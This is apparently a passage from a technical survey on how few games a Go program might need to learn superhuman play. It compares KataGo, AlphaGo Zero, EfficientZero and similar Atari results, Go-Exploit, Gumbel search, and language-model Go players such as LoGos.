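KataGo's current public run began in November 2020 with the final networks from the previous run, so it was superhuman from the start. By mid-November 2026, KataGo's training site listed 106.3 million training games from this run alone, or 2,126 times the survey's limit. Volunteers' computers had added 57,283 games in the previous 24 hours, more than Lee's estimated lifetime total.

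In March 2026 a contributor released a strong new network trained mostly on KataGo's existing public games, using a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters). This suggests that better training can get more out of games already played, though the network had tens of millions of them to learn from. In August KataGo's training run began switching to transformers, the type of network behind language models, which the site describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models.

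### What the counts leave open

Because these projects aimed to play well or to use little computing power, their totals are only upper bounds, probably loose ones, on the number of games a program needs. In *KataGo self-play learning game samples*, Wu (posting as lightvector, 2019) explained that the hardware produces thousands of games in parallel early in training, so each round might as well include them "even if you didn't need them all". He wrote that the supply of games does limit training later on.

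The programs also reused their games very little. Assuming 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run trained on each position about 1.5 times on average, and ELF OpenGo's run less than once. KataGo trained on each position about four times, compared with about 190 times in the original AlphaGo's imitation stage. A lab with few games could reuse them much more and do far more computation to search each position.

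Training more on each game helps only up to a point. When Tian and colleagues let the number of new games fall well below ten per training batch, learning suffered, probably because the network was memorising its games. AlphaGo Zero trained successfully with seven, so the threshold depends on the design. In one of Wu's tests, KataGo used a full 600-position search on every turn and so played fewer games. Memorisation was a serious problem until he doubled the pool of recent positions it trained on, and some may have remained even then. AlphaGo Zero would have had to go over each position about 140 times to train for as long as it did on only 50,000 games. Longer training alone is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of games needed to a human's, and a program would need a better way to learn from the few results it has.

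## Experiments on learning games from little experience

Most research on learning from limited experience uses video games. The best programs outscore ordinary people at just over half of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. Some of their techniques would help a Go program get more out of 50,000 games, but outscoring an ordinary Atari player is far easier than beating a Go champion. Work on board games and language models has mostly saved computation or used far more than 50,000 games.

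### The two-hour Atari test

The test, known as Atari 100k, allows a program 100,000 decisions in each game. The program holds each action for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play. It learns each game separately. Researchers then express its score as a fraction of a human's:

(program's score − random score) / (human's score − random score)

Random play therefore scores 0% and the human 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the human players also had about two hours to get used to each game.

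They started with MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that reuses old play. As its network improves, the program searches stored positions again with the newest network and trains on the results, so an old position can keep supplying better training targets without more play. On the two-hour test, the program's median score was only 23% of the human's.

Ye and colleagues made three changes to produce EfficientZero:

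- **More detailed feedback on the learned model.** MuZero learns how a game works only from rewards, position values and move choices, which give it little information per step. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted for the next step with the one it computes from the real next frame. A hidden state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so every frame corrects the model in much more detail.
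- **Predicting total rewards.** In Pong, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately.
- **Correcting old results.** A stored game shows what happened when a weaker version of the program chose the moves. EfficientZero uses only the first l rewards from the stored game, then searches again from the position it has reached.

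The third change gives each stored position the target value

z = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(l−1) u_(l−1) + γ^l ν.

Each u is a real reward, ν is the value from the new search, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. l is smaller for older games.

EfficientZero's median score was 109% of the human's. DQN, an earlier Atari program, had a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

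*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 129%, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed its program as the best on this test in July 2025. Two papers from 2026 report strong results from programs that don't search ahead. *From Observations to Events* presents EASimulus, which learns to predict which parts of the picture will change. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* presents a program that averages several networks and limits runaway growth in their estimates. The table lists this program as "regulated Q-learning" and also includes BBF, a 2023 program that uses a large network and reuses its experience heavily.

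| Program | Mean | Median | Average of middle half | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Reanalyze | 56% | 23% | – | 5 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | – | 14 |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 243% | 129% | about 126% | 15 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | 182% | 77% | 100% | 12 |
| Regulated Q-learning (August 2026) | 180% | 105% | 107% | 14 |

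The 126% figure is an estimate based on the individual game scores that Wang and colleagues published, which don't exactly reproduce their stated mean and median. The 2024 program still leads on every measure in the table. Neither 2026 paper includes that program in its comparison, and *From Observations to Events* leaves out all programs that search ahead.

### Why Atari is a lower bar

The human score in the Atari test comes from someone with about two hours' practice. The equivalent in Go would be beating a beginner who had learned the rules the same day. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that even programs that average over 10,000% of the human score at Atari are still well behind the human world records.

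The averages also hide some very poor results. EfficientZero V2 scored nearly 14 times as much as the human at Breakout, but less than 5% as much at Seaquest and zero at Freeway. A program can do well on the test by excelling at the games that suit it, but a Go champion can steer a game towards positions the program plays badly.

The Go limit of 50,000 games, at 200 moves each, allows 10 million decisions, 100 times as many as the Atari test. But many Atari games award points throughout play, while a Go game gives only one result at the end.

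### What would carry over to Go

EfficientZero's most important change was to give its learned model detailed feedback. Without that feedback, its mean score fell from 194% to 88%. The change would do little for Go in its original role, because a Go program can use the rules instead of a learned model. Predicting total rewards doesn't help either, because Go has no rewards before the end of the game.

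Searching old positions again and correcting old results would both work in Go. The repeated searches might work better than in Atari because the program could use the real rules. If a player blundered late in a game, a new search from an earlier position could estimate that position's value better than the final result does. Removing this correction from EfficientZero lowered its median Atari score from 109% to 84%. The new estimate still depends on the program's own network, so it can repeat the network's mistakes.

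Atari researchers have also found ways to train a network longer on the same data without it memorising that data. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while the best-performing version of BBF makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many. To avoid memorisation, BBF periodically resets part of its network and keeps its parameter values small. A Go program limited to 50,000 games would need similar measures because it would have to train on the same positions many times.

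A bigger network is not enough on its own. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network about five times larger, and its middle-half average fell from 84% to 72%. When they trained five networks of the original size and averaged their estimates, the score rose to 96%. All three programs made only two updates per step, which is why BBF scores lower here than in the table. The five networks needed about eight times the computation of one. That would be reasonable for a Go program with few games and plenty of computing power, but the gain is small beside the 20-fold reduction in games that KataGo would need.

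### Go-Exploit and Gumbel search

Trudeau and Bowling (2023) tested Go-Exploit on 9×9 Go in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. AlphaZero starts every training game from the empty board, but Go-Exploit starts many of its games from stored positions. Some versions store positions from previous games, and others store positions that appeared only in a search. Go-Exploit therefore trains on more varied positions, especially late in the game.

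The four versions of Go-Exploit won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero after 300 rounds of training, and 64% to 67% after 900 rounds. They also predicted results better, with a mean squared error of 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.29 for AlphaZero.

These comparisons gave both programs the same number of positions, but not the same number of games. Go-Exploit often starts its games partway through, so they are shorter and it plays more of them, at least 132,000 over the whole run compared with about 67,000 for AlphaZero. Go-Exploit saves positions and computation, but Trudeau and Bowling think it learns faster partly because it gets more game results, and the survey limits the number of games. The experiment doesn't show that Go-Exploit would beat AlphaZero with an equal number of games.

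Gumbel MuZero, introduced in 2021, lets searches use less computation. An ordinary search with only a few simulations can't try every legal move and may choose a worse move than the network would alone. Gumbel MuZero adds a random number to the network's score for each move and keeps the K moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing K different moves according to the network's probabilities. It divides its simulations among those moves, drops the weaker half and repeats until one is left. If its value estimates are accurate, the chosen move is on average at least as good as one drawn from the network.

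Wang and colleagues adapted this search for robot control. In their tests, it did better with eight simulations per decision than an older MuZero search did with 50. This greatly reduces the computation, but not the number of games. Searches that need little computation are most useful to a lab that wants to play more games, while a lab limited to 50,000 games could search each position deeply.

### Learning from human games

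A program can also learn from game records without playing. The original AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 human games and predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen. Silver and colleagues reported that it won 55% of its games against Pachi, a program of about 2-dan amateur strength, when it chose moves without search.

Tree search made the program much stronger, but the variant with search and no value network, rated 2416, would still be expected to win only about 6% of its games against Fan Hui, who was well below the world's best. Adding the value network raised the rating by another 474 points.

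Fifty thousand games of the same length would supply about 9.2 million positions, less than a third as many as AlphaGo's policy network was trained on. Silver and colleagues don't report a version trained on so few, but in their other tests, small differences in accuracy had a large effect on playing strength. A network that predicted 54.6% of human moves won 36% of its games against AlphaGo's standard network, while one that predicted 55.9% won 67%. If training on fewer games lowered accuracy by even one or two percentage points, the program would probably be noticeably weaker.

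### Language models that play Go

Each of these programs has to learn its game from scratch. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives this as a main reason they need so much experience, and notes that even AlphaZero didn't carry knowledge from one game to another. Language models start with broad knowledge from text, but this has not given them much skill at Go.

*Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict almost perfectly how the board would look after a move. Teaching it to play well by imitation required so many resources that the researchers tested it only on related tasks, such as estimating the score.

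Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, got much further with LoGos, a language model that explains its moves in words. They collected more than 5 million games by strong amateurs and professionals and had KataGo analyse 10 million positions from them. LoGos first learned to reproduce these analyses, then practised choosing moves, with higher rewards for those KataGo ranked highly.

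On a test of 1,000 positions, LoGos chose one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time. The rate was 87.8% for a KataGo network that imitates top human players, 67.4% for one that imitates beginners, and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from early 2025. Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level. The test is weak evidence for that, because beginners' moves also match KataGo's candidates about two-thirds of the time, and a player who chooses well on most turns can still lose through one serious mistake.

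LoGos also far exceeds the survey's limit of 50,000 games. It trained on 100 times that many, and its teacher, KataGo, had learned from millions more. Pretraining could not replace this training data. When Ma and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and started with practice, none of their models reached even beginner level on the test.

LoGos does reveal a loophole in the survey question. Its 10 million positions would fill 50,000 full games. A lab could have KataGo analyse every position in 50,000 games and train a new network on the analysis. That network might become very strong, and a literal count would include only the 50,000 games, even though most of its knowledge would come from KataGo's training.

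### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests general AI models on small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals they must discover by playing. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models at the time scored under 1%.

A high score would show that a model can work out the basics of an unfamiliar game by playing it. It would be much weaker evidence of expert strength, because ordinary people can solve these games too. Go professionals take many years to reach the top of a game that a person can understand in an afternoon.

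The models' parameters also stay fixed during the test, so anything they learn about a game is in the record of play they are working from. If a model learned Go by keeping notes on its own games, those games would not count as training games under a literal reading, however many it played.

### Using more search and fewer games

A lab limited to 50,000 games could spend far more computation on each game. The table compares AlphaGo Zero's three-day run with two ways of using 50,000 games, assuming 200 moves per game.

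| Plan | Games | Positions | Simulations per move | Total simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 980 million | 1,600 | 1.6 trillion |
| 50,000 games, same search | 50,000 | 10 million | 1,600 | 16 billion |
| 50,000 games, same computation | 50,000 | 10 million | 157,000 | 1.6 trillion |

At AlphaGo Zero's speed, 157,000 simulations would take about 39 seconds. A game would last a little over two hours, but a lab could play thousands at once.

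Deeper search should give the network better moves to imitate. When Silver and colleagues increased the original AlphaGo's hardware from 64 to 280 graphics processors, with two seconds per move, its rating rose by 231 points, enough to win about 79% of games against the smaller system. The benefit would be smaller early in training, because a search in the opening relies on the network's estimate of who is ahead, and an untrained network's estimates are uninformative. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions and use the rules to find the winner, so the program would have to learn the endgame first and work backwards.

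The lab could save some computation to search old positions again. Searching all 10 million positions ten more times, with 1,600 simulations per position each time, would use only about a tenth of the total. This would keep improving the training targets, but most positions from early games would still come from weak play. Trudeau and Bowling point out that MuZero Reanalyze plays no new games from the positions it revisits, which limits what it can discover. Training on positions from inside the search, as some versions of Go-Exploit do, would add variety. The more a program does this, the more it depends on imagined games not counting towards the limit.

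Some researchers have accepted more training games in exchange for less computation. Scheiermann and Konen (2022), in *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, trained programs without tree search and added it only when the programs played opponents. Their Othello program trained in under two hours on an ordinary processor and beat Edax, a strong Othello program, at its seventh difficulty level. Training took 250,000 games for Othello and 6 million for Connect Four, although both games are much simpler than Go.

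None of these experiments limited a program to 50,000 full-size Go games while giving it far more search to compensate. Wu's test of KataGo with a full search on every turn comes closer, but it used only 600 simulations per move. A lab limited to 50,000 games could also make only limited use of his remedy for memorisation, a larger pool of positions.
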